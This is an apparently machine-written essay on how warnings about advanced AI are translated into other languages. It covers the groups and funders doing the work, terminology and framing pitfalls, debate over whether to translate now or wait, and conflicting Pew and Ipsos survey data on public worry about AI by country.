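# Translating AI safety messages into other languages

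## What is being translated, by whom, and how meaning is lost

Most warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) first appear in English. The texts range from slogans of a few words to reports of well over a hundred pages. Campaigners, charities, publishers and volunteers translate them into other languages. They want readers in Warsaw or Jakarta to understand the danger as readers in London do, but a translation can fail to achieve this even when each sentence is accurate.

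### The warning

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. AI security is the protection of AI systems and people against deliberate attack or misuse. "Multilingual AI safety" usually refers to how AI models behave in languages other than English, which is the subject of *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) and *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026).

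The most serious warnings concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most mental tasks, and superintelligence, which far exceeds the best people at nearly all of them. Many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology.

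Developers train an AI system by trial and error rather than writing its goals into it line by line. The blog essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* compares this to teaching a dog tricks with treats. After training, developers find it hard to tell what goals the system has learned. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. If alignment failed in a system far more capable than people, the result could be loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop the system. Advocates count this as an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

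People concerned about AI safety disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth, and they say they are not exaggerating. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the problem for decades. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who endorsed the book, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction but thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts a broader range of risks into malicious use (such as fraud and cyberattacks), malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks (such as damage to jobs and human autonomy).

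There is no single AI safety message to translate. Someone translating "the AI safety case" into Turkish first has to decide whether to translate Yudkowsky and Soares's case or Bengio's, because the two differ in tone and in their claims.

### What a word refers to and what it brings along

"Cheap" and "inexpensive" both refer to a low price, but "cheap" also suggests poor quality, which is why a shop prefers to call its own furniture "inexpensive". A word's connotation is the feelings and associations it has beyond what it refers to. Bilingual dictionaries are fairly good at matching what words refer to but much worse at matching connotations.

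Literal translation stays as close to the original wording as grammar allows. Adaptation changes the examples, arguments or tone so that the message serves the same purpose for a new audience. For example, a literal French translation of an American recipe that calls for a stick of butter keeps the stick, which means little in a French kitchen. An adapted version gives 113 grams, and perhaps replaces an ingredient that French shops do not stock. It is less faithful to the wording but produces a better cake. Adapting a warning about AI is harder because people can disagree about the warning's purpose. A translator who softens a claim to suit local taste may have adapted the message or replaced it with a different one.

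### Who does the translating

The most specialised organisation is Tlön, which translates online writing about existential risk, global priorities research and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its director, Pablo Stafforini, lives in Buenos Aires. Tlön has libraries of core texts in Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Turkish, and has listed libraries in Arabic, Chinese, French and Serbian as in preparation. The Spanish library held more than 650,000 words when it formally opened in March 2025. Tlön also plans to translate *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, into Spanish, French and Italian, and the appendices of the Yudkowsky and Soares book into Italian, Russian and Spanish.

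Much of the money has come from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that mainly advises Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz on their giving and has funded AI safety work since 2015. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving (2025) in November 2025. Its translation programme made about 40 grants worth roughly $950,000, averaging about $24,000 each, mostly to people who translated part-time into one language. *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program*, a post by a member of its staff, records the end of that model in November 2023. The funder now wanted larger projects, each led by someone who would work on translation full-time for at least six months, hire and pay professional translators, and check their output. It was open to most languages with more than five million speakers and especially wanted applications for Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese, which had attracted few. Its decision to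 fund translation went against earlier advice from within the same movement to delay most of it.

The post cautions that translations also need to be distributed. In early 2026, months after Tlön's Spanish library opened, *Starting a Spanish language AI safety newsletter* (2026) reported very little rigorous material in Spanish and noted that many foundational texts still had no official translation. The library may hold more about effective altruism than about AI, or the writer, who was new to the movement, may never have come across it.

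Translators need the publisher's agreement to translate a book, so the grant programme concentrated on free web content. A foreign publisher that takes on a book normally arranges the translation itself, and some wait to see how the English edition does before they decide. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute therefore had to find translators only for the online supplement to their book, which it expected to reach between 150,000 and 300,000 words. It also looked for second readers to check the translations.

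National volunteer groups have produced many translations, mostly in bursts. The EA Forum's *Translation* page, an index of posts on effective altruism's main discussion site, shows an Italian group posting dozens of essays between December 2022 and April 2023, and a Japanese group doing much the same from summer 2023. It also lists groups in Brazil and Ukraine. The Italian and Japanese series both include articles on why AI might threaten humanity, alongside essays on comparing charities, animal welfare and how to estimate quantities. A newcomer to either series encounters the AI warning as one part of a philosophy. That may help with some readers and put off others, and someone translating individual sentences has no control over it.

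Volunteer translations also go out of date. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, warns on its page *Translations of our content* that translations may lag behind its updated English articles. The German version of its article on preventing an AI-related catastrophe dates from March 2023, so unless someone has revised it, it describes AI as it was more than three years ago.

Campaigns translate their messages to get people to act. PauseAI Global (2026) describes itself as a citizens' movement that wants to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems until binding international safety standards exist. Its charter sets up a federation whose chapters share one message and keep significant local autonomy. According to PauseAI, national groups typically run their own websites and do their own lobbying and press work, and most depend on volunteers. Local autonomy could conflict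 with the shared message, since a chapter that reworks the argument for local readers may end up with a different one.

The movement has built software that uses language models to generate each language version of its website. The developers' notes on PauseAI's code define localisation as translation that also accounts for cultural context and local conventions. This is close to adaptation as defined above, but a model asked to adapt a text may not do so. The main version of the site was still set to English only when the developers drafted PauseAI's *Localization (L10n) Developer Guide*.

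Most people who read no English probably never open any of these translations. *Why haven't we auto-translated all AI alignment content*, a forum post, argues that these people depend on local elites to decide which foreign ideas deserve attention, and gives the example of a Dutch summary of *AI 2027*. The post offers no figures, but the claim is plausible. If it is right, journalists working to deadlines are among the more important translators in the field.

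### What each kind of text has to do

A slogan has to be remembered and repeated by people who have read nothing else. It has no room for a definition, so it conveys nearly all its meaning through connotation. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also a slogan, and its force depends on a rhythm that may be lost in translation.

The case for literal translation is stronger for a petition, because every signatory has to agree to the same thing. The thirty-word operative text of the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute has counted 134,015 signatures, and the early signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of left and right, according to the Center for AI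 Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. A coalition that wide depends on exact wording. If "prohibition" became "pause" in one language, or if one of the two conditions became vaguer, people would have signed different demands.

Flyers, press releases and emails to politicians are meant only to get one person to take one step. PauseAI gives its volunteers guides to all of these and to lobbying in the United States. A word-for-word Polish translation of the lobbying guide would accurately explain how to approach the US Congress, but not how to lobby Polish politicians. A translator can also change almost everything in a flyer except the request it makes.

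Essays and books depend on sustained reasoning, and a reader who can't follow one step will usually blame the argument rather than the translator, so terms must stay the same throughout. Yudkowsky and Soares want their book to rally enough decision-makers and ordinary people to prevent the creation of superintelligence, so it has to persuade as well as explain, and readers have to want to finish it.

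A policy report has to let officials from different countries discuss the same thing. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and they include a long glossary. It defines a "loss of control scenario" as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, while "passive loss of control" describes people gradually losing control by handing over too many decisions to AI. A translator who merges the two terms to make the prose smoother damages the report, even if no reader complains.

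### Three ways a translation fails

The simplest translation failure is a wrong word. *Translating Everything with LLMs* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 translated a jargon-heavy essay on AI policy into 17 languages for about $45, and the writer's friends read some of the results. The Polish version translated "alignment" as *wyrównanie*, a word for levelling a floor or settling an account. A phrase about closing the gates *to* AGI became closing them *for* AGI. The evidence is thin because the writer was fluent in only one of the 17 languages and relied on one friend's impression each for Polish, French and Greek. The model also dates from 2025, and its successors probably make fewer such errors. But these errors are at least easy for an attentive bilingual reader to find.

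Wrong associations are harder to catch because each word is correct according to the dictionary. A Polish government document on alignment used *wychowywanie*, the word for bringing up a child. The word is defensible as a name for shaping behaviour over time, but it also suggests parents, school and a pupil who will probably turn out well, which is more reassuring than most advocates would want. German speakers tried to address this problem for "longtermism" (the view that people should give great moral weight to the far future) by holding a translation contest with a €250 prize and then surveying other Germans about the options. Whole texts can have the same problem. The friend who read the Greek version of the policy essay found it accurate but thought that no Greek would write like that.

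Sometimes the English is already misleading. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* distinguishes several loose uses of "alignment", including calling a model "aligned" when nobody can verify it, and argues that all of them make the situation look better than it is. A faithful translation would give readers the same false reassurance.

The remaining failure is that the argument does not matter to its readers, which can happen even when the translation is flawless. Every message has a frame, the aspect of an issue it puts first, such as jobs, children or extinction, and a frame that works in one country may not work in another. The *International AI Safety Report* has forewords by two ministers, neither of whom leads with extinction. Kanishka Narayan, for the United Kingdom, writes about trust, adoption and prosperity. Ashwini Vaishnaw, for India, ties AI safety to inclusion and institutional readiness,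 and calls for fair access to computing power and data. Forewords are diplomatic, and India was about to host a summit on AI, so Vaishnaw's is better evidence of what the Indian government wished to put first than of what Indians worry about. Still, a Hindi text about extinction alone, however well written, would not address the concerns he raised. Familiarity with AI also varies between countries. The report puts the share of people who use AI above 50% in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so an opening that appeals to the reader's own experience of chatbots will miss most people in those regions.

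An accurate translation can still fail to get readers' attention, and a bilingual proofreader won't catch this because the text contains no errors. *AI safety briefing in PT and ES* describes one attempt to avoid the problem, an automated daily briefing called Horizonte IA. It draws on more than 50 sources and chooses a different lead story for each language. The Portuguese edition leads with whatever most affects Portuguese-speaking countries, and the Spanish edition leads with news of the Hispanic world. A weekly companion for non-technical readers explains each story through an analogy from popular culture. Both are early versions, and the developer's announcement gives no readership figures, so it is too soon to tell whether choosing news for each audience draws more attention to AI safety warnings than translating them would.

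## Deciding whether to translate, write anew or wait

Someone who wants to warn people in another country about AI can translate an English text, ask a local writer for a new one, or wait until they know the audience better. Effective altruists have argued over this choice since at least 2018. They were mostly discussing how to spread their whole movement, which is harder to explain than a single danger, so only part of the argument applies to AI safety.

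### The case for waiting

The best-known argument for waiting is Benjamin Todd's *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018). Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and had spent a year looking into the prospects for effective altruism in China. He concluded that most translation should wait, and wait longer the more the language, culture and politics differed. He considered French relatively safe, though still worth delaying, and thought Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic should wait longest.

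His main worry was what he called lock-in. A wrong message can damage years of later work, because articles stay online and first impressions are hard to change. 80,000 Hours had become known for "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and many people still thought this was its main advice after years of denials. In China the government might also censor the whole subject.

Todd also thought that nuance was easy to lose. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, for instance, suggested a great deal of self-sacrifice. Avoiding such mistakes takes people who write very well in the new language and understand the ideas in depth, and there were few of them. The English texts were also going out of date. *Doing Good Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill's introduction to the movement, concentrates on charity and global health, while by 2018 Todd cared more about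 careers, policy and global catastrophes.

Finally, he argued that mass outreach oversimplifies complicated ideas and attracts the wrong kind of support. As a hypothetical illustration, a deeply involved person might put in ten times as much effort as a casual supporter, ten times as effectively, and so achieve a hundred times as much.

Todd proposed starting with people instead of texts. A few people who knew both the local culture and the ideas would talk to friends, to existing members who spoke the language, and to those people's contacts. Small lectures and discussion groups would follow. Once the community had about 100 members, it would start writing and try its drafts on people it already knew. It would publish only after a lot of testing, and would prefer books and podcasts to short articles. Most of the texts would be new. Todd suggested imagining what MacAskill would have written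 if he had been Chinese.

An obvious difficulty is that people can't join a group they have never heard of. Todd replied that, in a recent survey of the movement, more people had joined through personal referral than through any other route, and that the media had played a comparatively small part. The survey can't settle this, because it leaves out people who had nothing to read and so never joined.

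In January 2022 Todd added a note saying he might have been too negative about smaller, culturally closer countries. He had become more favourable to expansion, partly because the movement might already have reached the easiest recruits in English-speaking countries. He still wanted to start with a capable native-language team and then invest heavily, rather than translate piecemeal.

### Is lock-in real?

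The best evidence for lock-in from another language is a comment about Germany and Switzerland under Todd's essay. Jonas Vollmer, who had led the Effective Altruism Foundation there, agreed with Todd and described mistakes he thought had been easy to avoid. People kept believing effective altruism was only about donating. They also saw it as the practical arm of the philosopher Peter Singer's views, and many press articles about the movement quoted Singer on infanticide.

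This is good evidence that a first impression can last, but weak evidence that early translation caused it. English speakers also took effective altruism for a charity movement, as Todd complained. Vollmer added that journalists kept steering interviews towards donations even when their interviewees were up to date. He also pointed out that the introductory books had come out in German while much of the more advanced material had not, which suggests that more translation might have helped. A proper test would compare a country where the movement translated early with a similar one where it waited, but nobody seems to have done this.

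The closest thing to a measurement comes from *Translations*, an account by the volunteers who run the main Portuguese-language site on effective altruism. It covers seven years of work and almost 400 posts. The older posts often get more than ten times as many views as the new ones, and some of the most popular pages are outdated or amateurish. So early texts do keep their readers, but the volunteers can correct or delete their own pages, which they can't do with a newspaper article.

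The same volunteers also give a reason to doubt that waiting protects anyone. For some time, one of the top Portuguese search results for the movement was an attack on "defective altruism" by the head of Charity Navigator, an American charity evaluator. Later, the second video result on Google, after a talk by Singer, described the movement as an NGO that uses artificial intelligence to pick the best donation. In Germany in 2022, a search for "longtermism" brought up two major newspaper articles that made the idea look unrealistic and potentially dangerous, but no explanation by its supporters.

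The risk of making a bad first impression that lasts is a reason to wait only where nobody else is discussing the subject. Elsewhere, other people are already making first impressions, and if first impressions last, theirs will too. Effective altruism in China may have been undiscussed in 2018, but AI hardly is in any large country now. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, for example, was due to appear in simplified Chinese and other languages regardless of what volunteers decided about their own texts.

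The argument is stronger for vocabulary, because a small group will struggle to replace a word once journalists and officials have adopted it. So it makes sense to spend several weeks on a couple of dozen key terms even when the rest of the text is urgent.

### How Todd's other arguments apply to AI

David Moss, another commenter, thought that most of Todd's argument was against mass publicity rather than translation. Todd answered that in practice people who translate a text then share it widely. Moss knew several leaders of small groups who wanted something in their own language to read with their members and had no plans to broadcast it. Both could be right about the people they knew. The distinction is useful for AI safety because a reading list for a study group carries much less risk than a national press campaign.

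Moss also answered the point about outdated texts. If *Doing Good Better* misled foreign readers, it misled English readers too, and the remedy was to write a better English book and translate that. The new book would also need updating after a few years, so a group that waited for a final version would never translate one.

Texts about AI go out of date faster than texts about charity. 80,000 Hours' list of Spanish translations includes two chapters from the 2017 edition of its career guide, and none of the problem profiles on it is about AI. When one translator asked for permission to use an essay from the movement's own handbook, the group that first published it advised against translating it because the organisation's views had changed.

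Updating a translated web page has become cheap, but correcting a printed book is still expensive. The trial in *Translating Everything with LLMs* produced drafts in 17 languages for about $45, so a small group can redo a page whenever the English changes, as long as someone is available to check the translation.

Moss noticed a tension in Todd's position on nuance. If even a faithful translation of a popular book strays too far from the movement's current views, then new texts by scattered local groups could stray further. The risk is greater with a warning about AI, where people may disagree only about whether to say "could" or "will". The Portuguese volunteers avoid this risk by not correcting authors. If they think an author is wrong, they ask whether the text is worth translating. That is sensible for an essay by a named author, but it doesn't help with an introduction for newcomers,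 which needs local examples and a natural tone more than any particular author's sentences.

The hundredfold calculation applies only to some work on AI. Todd was counting people who would devote their careers or a fifth of their income to doing good, and a research group looking for staff also needs people with that kind of commitment. A campaign for a law needs many people who care a little, because they vote and answer opinion polls, and a hundred enthusiasts can't replace them.

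The founder of the Czech group suggested a compromise of a very short message in the mass media, a few translated articles to lower the barrier, and conferences for everything else. Todd replied that the Czechs had in effect followed his advice, since they started with native speakers who already knew the English material. He also asked how accurately the press had described them, and the founder said it had done reasonably well, with one exception. The founder thought that a longer wait might have ended the group, because its members had plenty else to do. Building links abroad was also expensive. Even with a large fee reduction, one conference in Oxford would have cost more than a month's disposable income from an academic salary.

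### What the translators achieved

Open Philanthropy took the opposite view from Todd in 2022, when it invited applications for translation funding. It argued that a translator does a smaller version of the author's work. Translating an essay takes less skill than writing it, and the translator can pick the one essay in a hundred that has already proved influential. Readers are also less likely to find the ideas elsewhere if little else is available in their language. The funder accepted that political risk justified caution in some languages, but it saw no reason to keep waiting in French, Spanish or Japanese. Todd had wanted to leave Japanese and three other languages until last.

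By April 2025 the total had reached about $1,766,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for effective altruism related translation projects*. The money went to national groups in France, Germany, Japan, Norway and Vietnam, a Brazilian company, and individuals working in 13 languages. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, also lists a grant of $653,072 to Tlön for translating and distributing material on AI safety and related subjects.

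There is much less information about what readers did with the translations. In *Translations in Brazil*, Ramiro (2023) reported on an individual grant that paid for about 56,100 words of Portuguese, some 20,000 of them in a glossary. The translations gave a university course newer material than a 2015 handbook, which mattered because the course did not require students to read English. The website attracted less attention than he had hoped. He concluded that buying advertisements probably brings in more readers than adding pages, unless a translation supports a larger effort to build a community. The Portuguese volunteers, who declined Open Philanthropy's money, had about 25,000 views a year across their site, or roughly 60 per post.

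The organiser of a German project on longtermism worked on it for about ten hours a week over three months, with a professional agency and a translator from within the movement. The agencies varied considerably in quality, and proofreading took the most time, mainly because the style was wrong. The organiser ended up favouring original German texts for introductions and translations for scientific material, such as long articles on pandemics or AI risk. None of the texts was online when the organiser reached these conclusions, so they are not based on readers' reactions. A brief check of search traffic found that hardly anyone was searching in German for phrases like "doing good with your career". The organiser did not check "AI risk", which might have been more popular.

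Translations also need people to use them. A progress report on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects, covers an AI safety course in Portuguese. One Brazilian study group had become inactive, another was unsure how to continue, and a planned online programme had not started, though a third group was restarting and wanted the material. On this evidence, Open Philanthropy should have made distribution a requirement when it changed its programme in November 2023, rather than treating it as desirable but not essential.

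Tlön's Spanish library is the largest attempt to translate this material properly. Its 650,000 words include essays and hundreds of short encyclopedia entries, which explain ideas that may have no other introduction in Spanish. Every page has an audio version. Tlön planned to add two to four articles a month and to publish translations of recent work within a week of the English, which would solve much of the problem of translations becoming outdated. It did not publish readership figures when the library opened.

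Osmani (2026) chose to write new material for a Spanish newsletter that began in January 2026. Osmani planned to post weekly for three months in a conversational tone, starting with basic concepts, partly to learn the subject by explaining it. *ENAIS AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter Spanish Edition* advertised an online course in Spanish for February and March, facilitated by Osmani and a Mexican colleague. In April the Spanish-speaking AI safety community held its first in-person meeting, in Madrid. Osmani has also founded AI Safety Madrid and a group for women in the field.

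The newsletter came before most of the community, which is the reverse of the order Todd recommended. This is only one case, with no published reader numbers, and the newsletter may not have caused what came after it. Osmani came to the subject through an English-language course, so the Spanish material depended on someone who could already learn about the subject in English.

### Readers who already know English

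A common objection to translation is that the people most likely to care can read the originals. A Slovak software developer spent more than a year translating a long collection of essays on rationality, after friends warned that anyone serious about the subject would read it in English. By the developer's count, about five people in Slovakia were interested, and they had already read the English version. Russian translations of the same essays seem to have done better, perhaps because they had more potential readers.

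Ramiro largely accepts the objection for Brazil, where he thinks most potential recruits read English well enough, apart from some high-school students. But they are still more likely to read in Portuguese because of their friends, their interests and what websites recommend, so a translation competes for their attention even when they could read the English. He also thinks there is a slightly less than even chance that a translated book reviewed in a major newspaper would work better than web pages.

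When Yudkowsky and Soares's institute asked for help translating its online supplement, one reader asked why Dutch was on the list, since nearly all well-educated Dutch people read English. Another replied that many of them find reading a whole book in English a chore. The institute wanted a Dutch version partly because the foreign publishers would not print links to an English website in their editions. It still considered Dutch and Bulgarian likely candidates to drop if it had to cut languages.

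These examples are of people who joined or might join an English-speaking movement, and such people are bound to read English. Most of the Brazilian members Ramiro knew had found effective altruism through English sources, often while studying abroad. We would expect this if Portuguese speakers without English had no way to join. The objection is sound for a technical paper aimed at future researchers, who will need English for their work anyway, but weak for material aimed at voters, local journalists and many officials.

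### Does a shorter deadline change the answer?

Todd wrote in 2018 as if the movement had decades ahead of it. In May 2026, he told Qureshi (2026) in an interview about careers that AI research could be automated within a few years. But his scenarios in 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* range from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and he doesn't think everyone should bet on the shortest timeline.

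The sooner governments and companies will make the important decisions about AI, the better a later text must be to justify waiting for it. As a rough calculation, suppose those decisions are T years away and a text does the same amount of good every year until then. A group that waits w years gets T − w years of use from its text, so waiting is better only if the later text is more than T/(T − w) times as good. With 20 years left and a wait of three years, it has to be about 18% better, which a good local team could easily manage. With five years left and the same wait, it has to be two and a half times as good. With three years left, it would come too late to do any good.

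The calculation assumes that the early text does some good. If a clumsy translation makes officials dismiss the subject, publishing nothing would have been better, and short timelines leave less time to win them back. Overall, though, short timelines weaken the case for waiting, because lock-in would harm fewer years of later work. They also make the choice of reader matter more. Todd points out that a senior official has far more influence today than a new graduate, who may need years to acquire any. A translated briefing for the official is therefore more urgent than one for the graduate.

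### A rule for choosing

The choice depends first on what the reader should do next. If the next step is in English, such as applying to a research programme, the reader needs only enough material in their own language to reach that step. If the next step is to vote, question a minister or write a news story, everything they need has to exist in their language.

| Reader | Close language and culture, such as German for an English text | Distant language or culture, such as Japanese |
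|---|---|---|
| Future researchers who read English | Translate a short introduction and leave technical papers in English | The same, with more effort spent on meeting people |
| Students in a course or study group | Translate the core readings now | Translate them now, share them within the group and collect complaints |
| Officials and journalists | Translate reports closely now and offer a local contact | The same, once a local specialist has checked the key terms |
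| General public | Adapt a good English introduction, or have a local writer start again | Have a local writer start again and test the draft before release |

The type of text can be a reason to depart from the table. Petitions and policy reports need close translation everywhere. Slogans and introductions benefit most from being written anew. Anything hard to withdraw, such as a printed book or a national media campaign, needs longer testing than a web page.

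Political risk is separate from cultural distance, although Todd treated them together. Japanese is a distant language for an English writer, but publishing in it carries little political risk, so the distance is a reason to hire a Japanese writer rather than to delay. In China, a public campaign could bring censorship or endanger local people, so Todd's advice to begin with private conversations still looks right there. Even so, a group that waits should name the person building the local team and set a date to reconsider. It should publish sooner if misleading material already fills the search results.

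## What surveys show about worry over AI in different countries

Someone writing a local introduction from scratch has to guess what readers already think about AI, and opinion surveys are the easiest way to improve that guess. Several surveys now cover a dozen countries or more, but their results conflict. For example, Indians are among the most nervous about AI in one survey and among the least worried in another.

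### The main surveys

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey in 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American research organisation. Pew asked people how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel" and offered three answers. The median shares across the countries were 34% for more concerned than excited, 42% for equally concerned and excited, and 16% for more excited than concerned. Outside the United States, 28,333 adults took part between 8 January and 26 April 2025. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 countries and met them face to face in ten others, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria. Australians and Americans answered mostly online, the Americans in June.

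The market-research company Ipsos (2026) asks about nervousness and excitement separately. Its AI Monitor interviewed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. On average, 50% agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous, and 51% agreed that such products and services excite them.

Ipsos considers its samples representative of adults under 75 in 17 of these countries. In the other 15, which include Brazil, China, India and Indonesia, it warns that the people it reached are more urban, better educated or better off than the population as a whole. In 12 countries more than 60% of respondents say AI products excite them, and all of these except South Korea are among the 15 with unrepresentative samples. Much of the evidence that people in poorer countries are enthusiastic about AI therefore comes from samples skewed toward better-off city dwellers.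 People in Pew's nationally representative samples appear less enthusiastic. In Indonesia 14% were more excited than concerned about AI and 32% were more concerned than excited. In Mexico the figures were 13% and 35%.

Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, describe a 2026 survey by Public First, a British research firm, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third of respondents ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years. Asked whether AI would make society better or worse, Americans and Canadians gave the most negative answers on balance, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Nigerians gave the most positive answers, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

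The pollster Mandate asked nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other European countries about the effects AI was already having. According to Social Europe, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. But between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. A campaigner in Warsaw is therefore talking to many people who have not made up their minds.

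Pew has since run a larger survey, covering 37 countries. It again found a mix of concern and excitement about AI, along with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

Some other publications that appear to confirm survey findings independently are reusing the same data. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely quoted annual review, takes its chart of global opinion on AI products from Ipsos, so the chart adds no new evidence to the Ipsos results.

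The table compares the 2025 Pew survey with the 2026 Ipsos survey in 11 countries. All figures are percentages of adults.

| Country | Pew: more concerned | Pew: more excited | Ipsos: nervous | Ipsos: excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 10 | 64 | 33 |
| Canada | 45 | 9 | 67 | 26 |
| Australia | 49 | 13 | 67 | 36 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 13 | 62 | 29 |
| Germany | 29 | 17 | 41 | 37 |
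| Italy | 50 | 12 | 45 | 47 |
| Japan | 28 | 16 | 31 | 47 |
| South Korea | 16 | 22 | 40 | 74 |
| India | 19 | 16 | 63 | 79 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 14 | 43 | 76 |
| Brazil | 48 | 10 | 41 | 52 |

### Why India and Brazil change places

In the Ipsos survey, 63% of Indians and 41% of Brazilians say AI products make them nervous. In the Pew survey, 19% of Indians and 48% of Brazilians are more concerned than excited. Indians therefore appear more worried than Brazilians in one survey and less worried in the other. Chance can't explain this reversal, since Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people in each country and puts its margin of error at 3.5 percentage points.

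The reversal has several possible causes, but each would have to affect the two countries differently, because anything that affects both equally can raise or lower both figures but can't reverse their order. For example, Ipsos interviewed people in both countries online and Pew interviewed people in both face to face, so the interview method could explain the reversal only if it affected Indians and Brazilians differently.

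The difference in dates does not explain why the Pew and Ipsos surveys disagree. Ipsos did its interviews about a year after Pew, and opinion could have changed in between, but the two surveys already disagreed in 2025. Apeejay News gives Ipsos's figures for India that year as 66% nervous and 65% excited, and just under half of Brazilians told Ipsos they were nervous.

Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, while Ipsos has them rate each separately, so they can report plenty of both. In India, 63% said they were nervous and 79% said they were excited. These figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% must have said they were both. The Brazilian figures add up to only 93%, so there may be little overlap.

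Subtracting nervousness from excitement gives a rough equivalent of Pew's question. The result is plus 16 for India and plus 11 for Brazil, so Indians again appear less worried. Ipsos also asked people to weigh benefits against drawbacks, and 80% of Indians agreed that AI products have more benefits, compared with 56% of Brazilians. The reversal therefore appears only when nervousness is measured alone.

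Many people in China also worry about AI without judging it to be bad overall. In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2025), 67% of people in China were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, but only 10% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. An advocate could accurately quote the first figure and an AI company the second.

The format still leaves much of the difference between the surveys unexplained. The same subtraction in the Pew survey gives minus 3 for India and minus 38 for Brazil, a gap of 35 points, compared with five points in the Ipsos survey.

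The Pew and Ipsos surveys questioned very different groups of people in India. Pew found that 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, 32% a little and 35% nothing, while 19% gave no answer. In the Ipsos survey, 82% of Indians said they had a good understanding of what AI is. Ipsos (2026) describes its Indian interviewees as affluent online consumers, all from the top class in the scheme that Indian market researchers use.

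It is less clear how this affects the answers. Pew found that people who have heard a lot about AI tend to be more excited about it, which would make a well-informed Indian sample more excited but not more nervous. But Ipsos found that adults under 35 were both the most excited age group, at 56%, and the most nervous, at 52%. Perhaps people who use AI a lot feel both emotions more strongly. This would help explain the high Indian figures, although Ipsos also found that people with higher incomes were the least nervous.

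Pew found that 60% of Brazilians aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 32% of those under 35. An online sample of urban, educated Brazilians probably misses many of the most worried people. Even young Brazilians, though, were more concerned than Indians as a whole.

Researchers can reduce this problem. Rutgers University's *Generative AI*, which tracks AI use in India, adds face-to-face interviews in rural areas to an online panel. It then weights its 1,795 respondents by age, gender and urban or rural residence to match the population. The project measures use rather than worry, but a survey of worry could use the same method.

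In India 26% of people gave no answer to Pew's question about their feelings, against 5% in Brazil. Among those who did answer, 26% of Indians and 51% of Brazilians were more concerned. Even if everyone in India who gave no answer had been more concerned, India's total would have been 45%, still below Brazil's 48%. So missing answers explain only part of the gap between the two countries in the Pew survey. The missing answers may also mean that a quarter of Indians had no opinion for a campaigner to change.

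Pew asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, while Ipsos asked about AI products. A person can like a translation app and still dislike the spread of AI. Pew's word "concerned" also describes a judgement that something may go wrong, while Ipsos's word "nervous" describes a feeling of agitation.

Translation can change what a survey statement means. In the Spanish edition of the Ipsos report, the statements end in *me ponen nervioso* ("make me nervous" or "put me on edge") and *me entusiasman* ("fill me with enthusiasm"). But a summary page uses *emocionado* instead of the second phrase. This means "excited" in much of Latin America, but often means "emotionally moved" in Spain. In Brazil, *nervoso*, the obvious Portuguese translation of "nervous", can also mean irritable or angry. If Ipsos used it, some worried Brazilians may have disagreed with the statement because AI did not make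 them angry. This is a guess, and confirming it would require the Portuguese questionnaire.

There is weak evidence of a wider language effect. In the six Ipsos countries where most people speak English at home, 62% to 67% of people say AI makes them nervous, compared with 44% to 52% in the six Spanish-speaking countries. On Pew's question the two groups overlap, and 39% of people are more concerned than excited in each of the United Kingdom, Spain and Argentina. We would expect this pattern if "nervous" were easier to agree with than *nervioso*, but the English-speaking countries also share news and entertainment, which might explain the difference instead.

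This evidence suggests that the order of India and Brazil reversed mainly because of the separate ratings, with the unrepresentative samples probably explaining much of the rest. The Pew figure is the better guide for a message to the whole of Brazil, but the Ipsos sample is closer to the readers of an online campaign aimed at professionals in São Paulo.

The format of a survey question can have a large effect on the answers, even within one country and one language. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American surveys. Many people chose a middle answer when they could, including 37% in Pew's latest survey. Only 9% gave a positive answer in that survey, the same share as in a Gallup survey. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, though the size of the gap varied with the wording. Wording matters more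 in India because opinion there is more mixed.

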